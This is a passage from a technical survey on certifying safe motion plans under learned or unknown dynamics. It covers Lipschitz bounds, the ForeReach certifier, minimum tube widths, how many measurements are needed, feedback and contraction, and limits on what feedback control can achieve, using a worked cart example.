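They then declared a bound that was far too low. The Lipschitz constant they found in the tested region was 31.710 times the declared value, but the readings passed the test. Without noise, ForeReach certified a plan that ran into the obstacle. With bounded noise, the same declaration passed again, and ForeReach abstained at step 7 only because the noise had widened the tube.

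Halving the declared bound made it even less accurate, yet the test rejected it in only 9 of 140 settings. The earlier result of no rejections in 140 settings with correct bounds shows that the test raised no false alarms, but not how many wrong bounds it would catch. In another experiment, the range of wrong bounds that passed the test but gave unsound tubes was about nine times as wide for an error with a hidden bend as for a linear one.

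### The price of caution

An engineer who worries about worn rails can declare a larger bound, at the cost of a wider tube:

| Declared L | Final interval | Result | Is the bound true on the worn rail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.768 to 4.832 | Certificate | No |
| 0.4 | 3.409 to 5.191 | Abstains | No |
| 1 | 2.15 to 6.45 | Abstains | Yes |

At L = 0.4 the certifier abstains, which prevents the collision. The interval contains the true final position of 5.0, but only by luck, because the declared bound is still false. On the undamaged track, where the cart stops safely at 4.3, the certifier also abstains at L = 0.4, so the engineer loses a safe plan. The plan loses its certificate if the engineer raises L by a fifth.

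Maddalena and Jones (2020), in *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates*, note that engineers commonly estimate the constant L by ad hoc methods and then add a safety margin. They show that as L grows, the midpoint of the envelope approaches *nearest-neighbour regression* with one neighbour, which copies the closest reading.

The cart's readings of 0 at x = 0 and 0.1 at x = 1 show how this happens. At L = 0.1, the midpoint follows the straight line between them. At L = 0.2, it stays at 0 until x = 0.25, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.75 and then stays level. At L = 1, it rises only between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55. Near each measurement, that reading alone sets both ends of the envelope, so the midpoint equals the reading. The region where this holds expands as L grows.

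Maddalena and Jones prove that as L grows, the average squared difference between the tube's midpoint and the nearest reading goes to zero, but the largest difference does not. Halfway between the cart's two measurements, for example, the midpoint is 0.05 at every L, while the nearest reading is either 0 or 0.1. A tube with a loose constant is still sound, but its midpoint predicts little more than the nearest reading does.

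### Smooth-looking data

It would be convenient to start with a large L and reduce it if the readings turned out to look smooth. A sound certifier cannot do this, because it must allow for every function that fits the readings and has a slope of up to L. Flat readings actually give the widest envelopes. Halfway between two exact readings y₁ and y₂ taken a distance d apart, the half-width is

(L · d − |y₁ − y₂|) / 2.

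With L = 1 and d = 1, the half-width is 0.5 if the two readings are equal. It is only 0.1 if they differ by 0.8, because the error must then rise almost as steeply as the bound allows the whole way between them.

Accepting a small probability of failure does not generally solve this problem. *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) developed the theory of *adaptive* confidence intervals, which would remain valid for every curve in a large class that includes rough ones, but become shorter whenever the true curve was smooth. According to the review *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012), the penalty for adapting is so large in many common cases that adaptation is essentially impossible.

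A small hidden change to the curve barely affects the data, as is also true when estimating the mean of an unknown distribution. So if an interval usually covers the top of a small bump when the bump is there, it cannot be much shorter when the curve is smooth.

By contrast, the review reports that a single estimate of a curve's value at one point can adapt to unknown smoothness, though its squared error is typically larger by a logarithmic factor. But an interval centred on the best adaptive estimate generally either misses the true value too often or is longer than necessary. We can therefore predict well without knowing L and still be unable to say how far off the prediction might be.

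### What can replace a known constant

*Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu, 2011) studies a problem where an algorithm can do without L. A player repeatedly chooses a setting from a continuous range and receives a noisy payoff. The player tries to lose as little as possible compared with always choosing the best setting. When the average payoff is Lipschitz with constant L, the lowest achievable loss depends on L, and earlier methods needed to know L to reach the best rate.

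Bubeck and colleagues first try settings across the whole range. They divide each coordinate into m equal parts and estimate L as m times the largest difference between the average payoffs of diagonally neighbouring cells. To show that this works, they assume that second derivatives are bounded by a number M. With exact averages, the estimate then lies between

L − 7M/m and L.

This estimate, too, can be too low but not too high. It can fall short by up to 7M/m, which is 0.7 when M = 1 and m = 10. Adding 7M/m would give a safe upper bound, but only someone who knows M can do that. The algorithm needs neither L nor M, because an estimate that is too low only increases its losses, whereas it can lead a certifier to issue a false certificate. A certifier that has only a few measurements from one part of the range also cannot sample the whole range first.

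Assuming a limit on the second derivative would not get the cart's plan certified either. With the limit H = 0.2 from the earlier comparison, the readings at 1 and 2 imply that the slope at x = 2 is at most 0.2. By x = 3.5 the slope could grow to 0.5. The fourth push may begin almost that far along the track, so the engineer would have to declare L = 0.5, and the certifier would abstain.

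## How narrow a sound bound can be, and where to measure

The cart loses its certificate when the declared bound rises from 0.2 to 0.4. One track that fits both the readings and the bound takes the cart to 5.191, so a better calculation could not restore the certificate. Only more data or a stronger assumption could rule that track out.

### A minimum width for every sound tube

The impossibility theorem forced an infinite width because the hidden bump could have any height. In their Theorem 2, Huang and colleagues put known limits on the size, slope and second derivative of the model error, which also limits the bump's height. They again compare two systems that produce the same data, one with the bump added and one with it subtracted. Every sound tube then satisfies

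half-width at the final step T ≥ a · ‖P G e_k‖ − C · a².

Here a is the height of the bump, e_k is the coordinate it shifts, and P converts a state into the coordinates that matter for safety. The matrix G and the number C describe how the rest of the plan changes the gap between the two systems.

The bump's height depends on how far r₀, the error function that fits the data, stays below the limits. Suppose the error's slope may not exceed 0.2, and r₀ has a slope of at most 0.1. A bump can then add a slope of up to 0.1 anywhere without breaking the limit. If a bump of height 1 has a maximum slope of 2, the bump can be 0.05 high. The limits on size and on the second derivative each give a maximum height in the same way, and the smallest of the three applies.

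At the step after the bump, the two states differ by 2a in coordinate k. From then on both systems follow the same equations, as long as neither run enters the bump again. A small difference at step s is multiplied by A_s, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. If the bump acts at step τ, the remaining steps together multiply the difference by

G = A_(T−1) · … · A_(τ+1).

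The final difference is therefore about 2a · G e_k, and half of its length in the safety coordinates gives the first term of the bound. P gives a change of heading no length, but G turns it into a change of position, which P does give a length. For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second with its heading off by 0.01 radians drifts about 0.2 metres sideways in a second.

The second term corrects for curved dynamics. At each step, a run can stray from this straight-line approximation by at most half the second derivative times the square of its distance from the r₀ run. That distance is at most a · M_s, where M_s limits how much a difference can have grown since the bump. Adding these deviations over the remaining steps gives

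C = ½ · Σ_s ‖P G_s‖ · H_s · M_s²,

where H_s bounds the second derivative at step s and G_s carries a deviation from the end of that step to the end of the plan. If the remaining dynamics are affine, C is zero and the final difference is exactly 2a · G e_k.

If ‖P G e_k‖ is 2 and C is 5, a bump of height 0.05 gives a minimum half-width of 0.1 − 0.0125 = 0.0875. The formula reaches its maximum of 0.2 at a height of a = 0.2. Taller bumps give weaker bounds because the correction grows faster than the first term, so Huang and colleagues never use them, even if the limits on the error would allow it.

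They evaluated the bound on their simulated vehicle for every bump time and coordinate that met the theorem's conditions. All 64 cases gave a minimum above zero, and the largest was 0.039228, or about 4 centimetres. It came from a bump at step 10, late in the plan, when few steps remained to build up the correction.

The four-centimetre minimum does not apply to ForeReach's own tubes, however, because the theorem limits the error's overall slope but does not include the zeros in ForeReach's table of Lipschitz constants. Those zeros rule out a bump confined to one small region of the state space, since such a bump depends on every coordinate, including position. A certifier that uses the zeros could therefore return a narrower tube and still be sound.

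### What fills the cart's tube

On the example track, the error is level beyond x = 1. With L = 0.2, a triangular bump can therefore rise from zero at x = 2.1, where the third push begins, to 0.2 · 1.1 = 0.22 at x = 3.2, and return to zero at 4.3. It changes neither the readings nor the first three pushes. Adding it takes the cart to 4.52 and subtracting it takes the cart to 4.08, so every sound tube must end with a half-width of at least 0.22. (The theorem requires a smooth bump, but rounding the corners costs as little height as desired.)

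This direct calculation gives a much better bound than the theorem's general method, which would allow a bump height of at most 0.055. The general method keeps the bump's radius below half the distance to the nearest other query and subtracts the steepest slope of r₀ anywhere on the track, even though r₀ is level around the bump.

ForeReach's tube for the cart ends with a half-width of 0.532. We can account for the difference by adding the sources of uncertainty one at a time:

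| Sources included | Final half-width | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| A bump at the fourth push | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| The unknown error at the third push | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Measurement noise of up to 0.05 | 0.476 | 0.216 |
| Treating each start and its error as independent | 0.532 | 0.056 |

With exact readings, the possible final positions run from 4.044 to 4.564. With noise, they run from 3.880 to 4.832, as shown earlier, so the smallest possible half-width is 0.476. A perfect certifier would therefore narrow the bound by only 0.056.

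Noise adds almost as much to the width as the bump does, because it affects all four pushes, and four times 0.05 is already 0.2. The theorem does not account for this part of the width because the two systems it compares have the same measurement noise and the same path up to the bump.

### Counting measurements

With a limit on the slope, the tallest possible bump is proportional to the gap between measurements. Halving every gap takes twice as many measurements on a line and 2ᵈ times as many with d coordinates.

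Suppose the model error depends on d coordinates, each scaled from 0 to 1, and has a Lipschitz bound of 1 when distance is measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. If the readings are exact and all equal, an envelope of ±0.05 everywhere requires a measurement within 0.05 of every point. Each measurement covers a cube with sides of 0.1, so covering the domain takes 10ᵈ measurements.

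| Coordinates that affect the error | Measurements for ±0.05 everywhere | Envelope from the largest full grid of at most 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | ±0.00125 |
| 2 | 100 | ±0.025 |
| 4 | 10,000 | ±0.125 |
| 8 | 100 million | ±0.25 |

If the engineer did not know that the simulated vehicle's model error depends on only two of its eight coordinates, 400 measurements would give only two grid points per coordinate.

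In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich and colleagues use a similar count to argue against deterministic guarantees. They start from a set that contains nearly all randomly sampled outcomes and ask how much it must grow to contain every outcome. Let h(x) be positive when the starting point x leads outside the set, and suppose h has a Lipschitz bound L. If h is positive on only a fraction ε of the unit ball in d dimensions, it can still reach

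L · ε^(1/d).

The worst case is a cone-shaped bump, h(x) = δ − L · |x|. It is positive within δ/L of the centre, a region that fills a fraction (δ/L)ᵈ of the ball's volume. Setting this fraction equal to ε gives δ = L · ε^(1/d). In six dimensions with L = 1, h can reach 0.1 even if only one starting point in a million leads outside the set.

The fraction ε that a random test can rule out is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so reducing the possible excess to γ takes about (L/γ)ᵈ samples. Choosing the test points deliberately does not avoid this, because a known result in optimisation shows that any method that only evaluates the function and knows its Lipschitz bound needs about as many. Dietrich and colleagues also point out that someone who knows a Lipschitz bound can often calculate a deterministic set without starting from a probabilistic one. They conclude that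 converting a probabilistic set to a deterministic one is rarely worthwhile when sampling is acceptable.

Their count is a worst case over a ball of starting points. It is less discouraging for a single plan with a known start, which passes through only a small part of the state space. It matters again when the tube widens in many coordinates at once, because the measurements must then cover a region instead of a path.

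Noise slows progress further. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, study measurements taken at random positions with a hard noise bound. They prove that both ends of the envelope approach the true function at least as fast as

(log n / n)^(1/(d + η)),

where n is the number of measurements and η describes how rarely the noise comes close to its bound. For noise spread evenly over its range, η is 1. Leaving the logarithm aside, this rate implies that halving the width takes about 4 times as many measurements with one coordinate, and 512 times as many with eight.

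Noise near its bound matters because extreme readings narrow the range of possible errors the most. Suppose two readings of the cart's error at the same position are 0.06 and 0.14. With a noise bound of 0.05, the first allows errors from 0.01 to 0.11 and the second from 0.09 to 0.19. Together they leave a range of 0.09 to 0.11. Two readings of 0.10 would leave the full interval from 0.05 to 0.15.

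Methods that average many readings do not depend on such extremes, and Huang, Roberts and Calliess expect them to converge faster when η is above 2. They have not proved that their own rate is the best possible. The result also assumes that the declared noise bound is exactly right. If an engineer declares 0.05 for a sensor that is never off by more than 0.03, the envelope stays at least 0.02 too wide on each side, however many readings there are.

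### The extra cost of a certificate

Finding a good answer can take far fewer measurements than proving that it is good. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) studies this difference for finding the maximum of an unknown function f. In one example, from nuclear engineering, f measures a hazard, and a safety authority may require a proven limit on its highest value. The method is given a Lipschitz bound L for f and exact values at the points it evaluates, and it may choose each point based on the earlier results.

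If f is constant, the first evaluation already finds a maximum. To certify that no other point is higher by more than ε, however, the method must search for hidden bumps everywhere, which takes about (L/ε)ᵈ evaluations. For a general function, the number needed is roughly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ.

The further an evaluation falls below the maximum, the larger the neighbourhood it rules out, because f can rise only at a limited rate. On the interval from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, the integral is 100 for a constant function but only about 8 for one that falls steadily with a slope of 0.5.

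Bachoc and colleagues prove that no certifying method can do much better than this formula, even one designed with full knowledge of f, because its certificate must hold for every function that satisfies the bound and matches the evaluations. Their lower limit is weaker than the formula by a logarithmic factor, and it weakens further as L approaches the true steepest slope of f. In one special case where L equals that slope, two evaluations are enough.

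A plan certifier has a similar measurement requirement, but it only has to show that errors along the plan cannot add up to a collision, so it does not need the same accuracy everywhere. More clearance allows a wider envelope, and doubling the allowed width reduces the number of measurements for a region by a factor of about 2ᵈ.

### Measuring where the plan goes

The experiments of Huang and colleagues show how much depends on the positions of the measurements. For the hand-designed vehicle plans, all the measurements lay in the corridor that the plans followed. For the blocks issued by a neural network, they compared a fixed grid with measurements placed in the regions that the blocks visit. The table gives the share of safe plans that ForeReach certified, without measurement noise:

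| Measurements | Hand-designed plans, corridor | Learned blocks, fixed grid | Learned blocks, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49.0% | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| 50 | 78.5% | 51.4% | 69.4% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 60.1% | 82.6% |
| 200 | 95.0% | 65.5% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.3% | 69.5% | 97.1% |

For the learned blocks, 50 measurements in the corridor were about as useful as 400 on the grid. Doubling the grid from 200 to 400 measurements added only 4 percentage points. The number of measurements still matters when data are very scarce. With 25 measurements, the result for the hand-designed plans had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points over ten repetitions, compared with 2 percentage points with 400, probably because so few measurements can easily miss part of the corridor.

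The comparison favours the corridor in one respect, because Huang and colleagues tested every layout on the same 750 blocks and so could place the measurements where those blocks would go. An engineer can run the policy in the simulator to predict its usual routes, but a new task may send it elsewhere.

They also compared ForeReach's decisions with each block's distance from the data, defined as the largest distance between any state on the block's simulated path and the measurement nearest to that state. ForeReach abstained on 5.1 per cent of the closest quarter of blocks and 95.9 per cent of the farthest quarter. Over 45,000 evaluations, the rank correlation between distance and abstention was 0.697, where 1 would be a perfect match.

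Distance is therefore a useful but rough warning sign. The distance used here includes position and heading, which do not affect the vehicle's model error, so a block can seem far from the data even when the data cover the relevant speeds and steering angles well. A third of the blocks came from the group of turns into the region without measurements, which probably explains part of the difference between the closest and farthest quarters.

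### A fourth measurement for the cart

Suppose the engineer has time for one more test of the cart. The fourth push adds far more width than any other, so a measurement near its starting interval should help most. The table shows where the tube ends if the new reading matches the example track:

| Position of the fourth measurement | Reading | Upper end with L = 0.2 | Upper end with L = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
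| None | – | 4.832 | 5.191 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.832 | 5.191 |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 4.732 | 4.991 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4.632 | 4.791 |
| 3.2 | 0.1 | 4.592 | 4.711 |

A measurement at 0.5 changes nothing, because the existing measurements at 0 and 1 are closer to where the pushes begin. A measurement at 2.5 narrows the tube, but not enough to certify the plan at L = 0.4. A reading of 0.1 at x = 3 brings the end of the tube to 4.791, short of the wall at 4.9, so the certifier issues a certificate instead of abstaining.

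At L = 0.2, the reading at x = 3 reduces the tube's final half-width from 0.532 to 0.332. The bump that fits at x = 3.2 shrinks from 0.22 to 0.04 because it now has only 0.2 of track to rise over.

Allowing for the worn rail described earlier requires the bound L = 1, and at that value more data are not enough for basic ForeReach. The method uses the largest distance from a measurement to any point of the starting interval, which is at least half the interval's length. Even with a reading of 0.1 at the centre of every later starting interval, the tube would end at 5.05.

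A certifier could avoid this by splitting each starting interval into pieces and calculating a separate envelope for each. With pieces 0.1 long and a reading at the centre of each, the cart's plan would need ten measurements: one at 0, one at 1, three between 2 and 2.2, and five between 3 and 3.4. If the readings again matched the example track, the tube would end at 4.65, and the plan would be certified even at L = 1.

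## What feedback adds, and its own limit

So far, the cart has carried out its pushes without correction. With a position sensor, a controller can adjust each push for the errors of earlier ones. It still cannot correct the error of the push it is about to make, because the sensor can measure that error only afterwards.

### The cart with a position sensor

Suppose the sensor reports the cart's exact position before each push. The engineer replaces the four fixed pushes with a rule that aims at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. From position x, the push towards a target p is

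u = p − x − m(x),

where m(x) is the midpoint of the envelope, the best single estimate of the model error at x. This midpoint is 0 at the start and 0.1 near 1, 2 and 3. The cart then misses each target by at most half the width of the envelope. With L = 0.2, this gives:

| Push | Begins between | Target | Largest miss | Cart then lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 and 1.05 |
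| 2 | 0.95 and 1.05 | 2 | 0.06 | 1.94 and 2.06 |
| 3 | 1.94 and 2.06 | 3 | 0.062 | 2.938 and 3.062 |
| 4 | 2.938 and 3.062 | 4 | 0.262 | 3.738 and 4.262 |

The engineer can calculate this tube before the cart moves, because it covers every position the sensor might report.

Part of the improvement over the original plan does not come from the sensor. A fixed plan can also subtract the expected errors, by using pushes of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9:

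| Method | Final interval at L = 0.2 | Largest L that still gives a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed pushes of 1 | 3.768 to 4.832 | 0.239 |
| Fixed pushes of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 | 3.532 to 4.468 | 0.495 |
| Corrected pushes with a sensor | 3.738 to 4.262 | 0.760 |

Better pushes lower the upper end of the tube by 0.364, and the sensor lowers it by another 0.206. The engineer can then declare a bound more than three times as large as before and still certify the motion.

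The controller can also learn during the run by calculating the model's error on each push from the push itself and the exact positions before and after it. For example, the error at the start of the third push limits the error at the start of the fourth. Using this information would reduce the last half-width from 0.262 to at most 0.225.

A less accurate sensor reduces the gain. If each reading after the start could be off by 0.02, the final half-width would be 0.287.

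Even with feedback, a false bound can produce a tube that doesn't contain the system's actual path. On the worn rail described earlier, where the error rises steeply beyond x = 2.5, the controller brings the cart to 1, 2 and 3 as intended. The error at 3 is 0.6 instead of the expected 0.1, so the cart stops at 4.5. It misses the wall but ends up outside the interval that the engineer calculated with L = 0.2.

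### Trajectories that converge

The first three half-widths in the feedback table barely grow because the controller removes the old error at every step. *Contraction theory* covers this effect for general systems. A controlled system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate.

In discrete time, suppose the nominal model and its controller together multiply the distance between two trajectories by at most ρ at each step, with ρ below 1. Suppose also that the model error, after any correction, moves the real system by at most ε per step. If the real system is a distance R(t) from the planned trajectory, then

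R(t+1) ≤ ρ · R(t) + ε.

Applying this repeatedly gives the radius of a tube around the plan:

R(t) ≤ ρᵗ · R(0) + ε · (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ).

The first term decays to zero, and the radius never exceeds the larger of R(0) and ε/(1 − ρ). For example, with ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a system that starts on the plan stays within 0.2 of it, however long the plan is.

Under a Lipschitz bound, ε itself depends on the tube, because a wider tube reaches farther from the measurements. If every planned state has a measurement with an uncertainty of ε₀, the error at a distance R from the plan can be as large as ε₀ + L · R. The tube then settles at a radius of

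ε₀ / (1 − ρ − L),

provided that ρ + L is below 1. The cart's controller cancels the old position completely, so ρ is zero. On a long track with a measurement at every target, its half-width would never exceed 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625. A fixed plan of 20 pushes on the same track would have a final half-width of at least 1, because an undetected offset of 0.05 could add to the error at every push.

Few systems are as simple as the cart. A vehicle's position error may grow briefly while the controller corrects its heading, even as the vehicle returns to the plan. Contraction theory therefore measures distance with a *contraction metric*, a ruler that can weight the coordinates differently at each state. If the metric stretches ordinary distances by factors between a and b, the final tube radius in ordinary distance is at most (b/a) · ε/(1 − ρ). A metric that stretches very unevenly can give a wide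 tube even if the trajectories converge quickly.

Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, review how to find such metrics. One method, CV-STEM, searches for the metric that minimises a bound on the long-run distance between the disturbed and the undisturbed system. The theory also covers learned models by treating the learning error as an outside disturbance. The long-run bound on the distance to the intended trajectory is then proportional to that error.

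*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) combines contraction with a Lipschitz bound on the model error. The error bound again grows with distance from the training points, so it varies along the route. The method trains the model, the metric and the controller to make the resulting tube small.

### Planning again after every step

*Predictive control* adds feedback in another way. The controller measures the state, plans several inputs ahead, applies only the first, then measures and plans again. A robust version requires each planned state to clear every obstacle by at least the half-width of the tube at that step. With the position sensor, the cart's last target could be as far as 4.637, because adding the largest miss of 0.262 still leaves the cart short of the wall at 4.9.

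Each new measurement restarts the tube from a single point. If the cart follows the original four pushes on the example track and the sensor shows it at 3.2 before the last push, the interval for its final position shrinks to between 4.01 and 4.59.

Having a safe plan now does not ensure that there will be one at the next step. A controller could drive a vehicle towards an obstacle, planning to turn, and then find no turn that passes the check. The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a state from which the system can stay safe, such as a standstill. If the next search fails, the controller continues with the old plan.

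Some predictive controllers use the envelopes described here. *Nonlinear model predictive control from data* (Canale, Fagiano and Signorile, 2014) uses the set-membership approach of Milanese and Novara. *Robust learning-based MPC for nonlinear constrained systems* (Manzano, Limon and colleagues, 2020) uses a learned model of the kind that Calliess studied. Conformal predictive controllers instead use sets that contain the true outcome with a stated probability.

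### Staying where the model is accurate

A planner can also avoid the regions where the model might be wrong. Knuth and colleagues build such a planner around a learned model g of the true dynamics f. They define a *trusted domain* D, a region of states and inputs close to the training data, and bound the model's error everywhere in it:

ε = L · b + e.

Here b is the largest distance from any point of D to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error at a training point in D. In the earlier one-dimensional example, L is 0.1919, b is 0.3633 and e is 0.1161, so the model's error is at most about 0.186 anywhere in D.

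To construct D, they first discard training points where the model is unusually inaccurate. They then draw a ball of radius r around each remaining point and enlarge the balls until r exceeds ε. Enlarging r by 1 increases ε by only L, so r eventually exceeds ε if L is below 1. A single nearby training point is then enough to show that a planned step stays inside D despite its error.

The controller resembles the cart's. At each step it measures the state and chooses the input that, according to the learned model, leads exactly to the planned next state. The real system lands within ε of that state, and the next correction starts from where it actually landed, so the errors do not accumulate.

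This works only if the system has at least as many inputs as state coordinates. It also works only if the corrected input is within the limits of the motors. The learned model has the form g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, so finding the input means solving a linear equation. Knuth and colleagues show that the correction changes the planned input u by at most

G · ε · (L₀ + L₁ · |u|) / (1 − G · L₁ · ε),

as long as the denominator is above zero. Here L₀ and L₁ are Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁, and G is the size of the inverse of g₁ at the planned state. For the cart, G and L₀ are 1 and L₁ is 0, so a position that is off by 0.062 changes the push by 0.062.

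The planner grows a tree of possible motions from the start towards the goal. It adds a step only if the step stays inside the trusted domain with a margin of ε, a valid correction exists, and a ball of radius ε around the new state is free of obstacles. A similar check at the goal ensures that the controller can hold the system there.

Knuth and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated systems. The table compares the bound with the largest distance from the plan in any run without obstacles:

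| System | Training points | Extra samples to estimate L | Estimated L | Bound ε | Worst error with feedback | Worst error without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 20.92 |
| Quadrotor | 9 million | 1 million | 0.216 | 0.134 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 2,475 | 275 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.142 |

For the quadrotor with feedback, Knuth and colleagues give 0.011 in the text but 0.008 in their results table. The benefit of feedback is clearest in the two-dimensional example, where the system without it drifted out of the trusted domain and far from the plan.

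Feedback could not make up for a plan that relied on an inaccurate model. With an ordinary planner that did not account for the trusted domain, the quadrotor's largest error averaged 10.59 with feedback and 4.29 without it. The controller calculated its corrections from the same inaccurate model, so they often increased the error.

With obstacles, the quadrotor completed 500 runs without a collision, and the arm completed 20. The arm used a different model for this test, trained on 15,266 points, and the arm's worst error of 0.107 was close to the bound of 0.111. Its collision check only sampled positions within the ball, so it did not prove that the whole ball was free of obstacles. The simulated quadrotor had six independent inputs for its six coordinates, while a real quadrotor has only four rotors.

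Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) later published a one-page *Correction to "Planning With Learned Dynamics"* in the same journal.

### What the probability covers

Three Lipschitz constants have to be estimated, one each for the model's error, g₀ and g₁. The estimates rely on *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Knuth and colleagues draw many random pairs of points, compute the slope between the points in each pair, record the steepest, and repeat the process to get a set of maxima. If the true constant is finite, these maxima should approximately follow a Weibull distribution, which in this form has a highest possible value. The estimate is the fitted highest value plus a margin for the uncertainty of the fit.

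The experiments use a margin that makes each estimated constant high enough with a probability of 97.5 per cent, or about 93 per cent for all three if the estimates are independent. These probabilities refer to the random samples used for the estimates, not to individual runs. If the constants are valid, the guarantee covers every plan that passes the checks, but a single constant that is too low may affect all of those plans.

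The 97.5 per cent figure is an approximation, because the theorem about maxima describes what happens as the number of samples grows without limit. Knuth and colleagues also use a standard statistical test to check whether the maxima fit a Weibull distribution, but passing only means that the samples show no clear conflict with it.

Both the fit and the test could miss a steep region. The arm has seven joint angles and seven inputs, and for the runs without obstacles the estimate of L used 275 samples. If a steep region fills 0.1 per cent of the domain, there is a 76 per cent chance that none of 275 uniformly random points lies in it. The estimate would then be the same as if the region did not exist. So the stated probability can hold only for model errors whose steepest parts fill enough of the domain for samples to fall in them.

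### How much uncertainty feedback can handle

All these controllers begin with a model or with measurements. Control theorists have also asked what feedback can do with neither. Take a system with one coordinate,

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where f is completely unknown and w is a bounded disturbance. The controller may use everything it has observed so far, and its only task is to keep x within some finite range forever.

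Xie and Guo found the exact limit in 2000. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, states it in terms of the slope of f over large distances. A function counts as having slope at most L if, for every ℓ above L, some finite number A satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ℓ · |x − y| + A for all x and y.

The function may therefore jump, as long as the jumps stay below some finite size. A single feedback law can keep every such system bounded if L is below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.914), but no law can do so for all of them if L is at or above that number.

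To see why feedback must fail above the limit, imagine an opponent who chooses the values of f as the system visits new positions. Suppose the positions visited so far fill an interval of width W, and the newest position is a distance d beyond one end. The slope limit lets the value of f there differ from its value at that end by up to Ld in either direction. After the controller chooses its push, the opponent can pick either extreme value. These values are 2Ld apart, so one of them sends the system at least Ld from the middle of the visited interval.

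That interval now has width W + d, so the next position lies beyond its end by at least

L · d − (W + d)/2.

Let q be the ratio d/W. The opponent can keep this ratio from falling if

q² − (L − 3/2) · q + 1/2 ≤ 0.

A positive q satisfies this inequality only if L is above 3/2 and (L − 3/2)² is at least 2, so L must be at least 3/2 + √2. The opponent can also start with a large enough ratio, because nothing restricts the first value of f. The visited interval then grows by at least 70 per cent at every step.

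The opponent can choose f before the run, because a feedback law is a fixed rule and the opponent can work out in advance how the law will respond. The chosen values all respect the slope limit, so McShane's formula from the section on computing tubes extends them to a single function on the whole line.

### Copying the nearest past position

Below the limit, a very simple controller succeeds. It finds the earlier position nearest to the current one and assumes that f has the same value here as it had there. It then aims at the middle of all the positions visited so far:

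u(t) = −(value of f observed at the nearest earlier position) + (lowest position + highest position)/2.

Once the nearest earlier position is closer than a chosen threshold, the controller can aim at a desired position instead of the middle. The controller never uses L or the size of the disturbance.

The table shows what this controller does, always aiming at the middle, when f is a straight line, the disturbance is zero and the system starts at 0 with a first push of 1:

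| Step | Position if f(x) = 2x | Position if f(x) = 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 9.25 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 21.875 |
| 5 | 5.563 | 48.813 |

With a slope of 2, each new position lies beyond the old interval by a smaller fraction of the interval's width than the one before. At step 5, the system lands inside the interval and stays there, because the gaps between visited positions are now small enough. With a slope of 3, the interval roughly doubles at every step. A controller that knew f was a straight line could easily handle either slope, but by the theorem it would fail on some other function of slope 3.

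Guo's survey also describes how the limit changes with the kind of uncertainty. In one case, f has a known shape but an unknown scale, and the disturbance follows a bell curve. Feedback can then keep the average squared position bounded even if f grows like x³, but not if it grows like x⁴.

Feedback can handle less uncertainty when the controller takes long blocks of actions without new observations. For a system that moves continuously while the controller holds each input constant for h seconds, some feedback law is sufficient when L · h is below log 4, or about 1.39, and none is when L · h exceeds 7.53. The survey leaves the range between them open. At a slope of 5 per second, a controller could succeed if it measured every quarter of a second, but not if it measured only every 1.6 seconds.

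A system with memory is also harder to control. If the next position depends on the last p positions and there is still only one input, the survey reports that no feedback law is sufficient when

L + 1/2 ≥ (1 + 1/p) · (pL)^(1/(p+1)).

For p = 1, this gives the familiar limit of 2.914. For p = 2 and p = 3, feedback fails from slopes of about 1.80 and 1.41. (The condition makes sense only for larger slopes, because the inequality also holds for slopes close to zero, where the system stays bounded without any input.) The survey leaves open whether feedback always succeeds below these values when p is above 1.

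### Many coordinates

The argument for one coordinate relies on the visited positions forming an interval with two ends. In a plane or a larger space, the visited positions have no such ends, and each coordinate of f can depend on all the others. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) proves that a sharp limit still exists for every number of coordinates d.

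Liu turns the opponent into a player in a formal game. In each round, the controller chooses an input and the opponent chooses the value of f at the current state. The opponent wins if the states become unbounded while the chosen values still satisfy the slope condition for some finite A. For every slope, one player has a winning strategy, and it is the same player whatever happened in the first rounds. If the opponent wins at one slope, it also wins at every larger slope, so a single threshold separates the slopes where the controller wins from those where the opponent wins. A theorem on extending functions then extends the opponent's chosen values to a full function f.

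The limit never rises as coordinates are added, and it approaches 1:

| Coordinates | The limit is at least | The limit is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.914 | 2.914 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.914 |
| 3 | 1.156 | 2.914 |
| 100 | just above 1 | 1.141 |
| 1,000 | just above 1 | 1.01975 |

For large d, the limit is about 1 + (log d)/(2d). The lower values in the table come from a nearest-neighbour controller. In 100 coordinates, its guarantee extends past a slope of 1 by less than 10⁻³⁰, which is negligible in practice.

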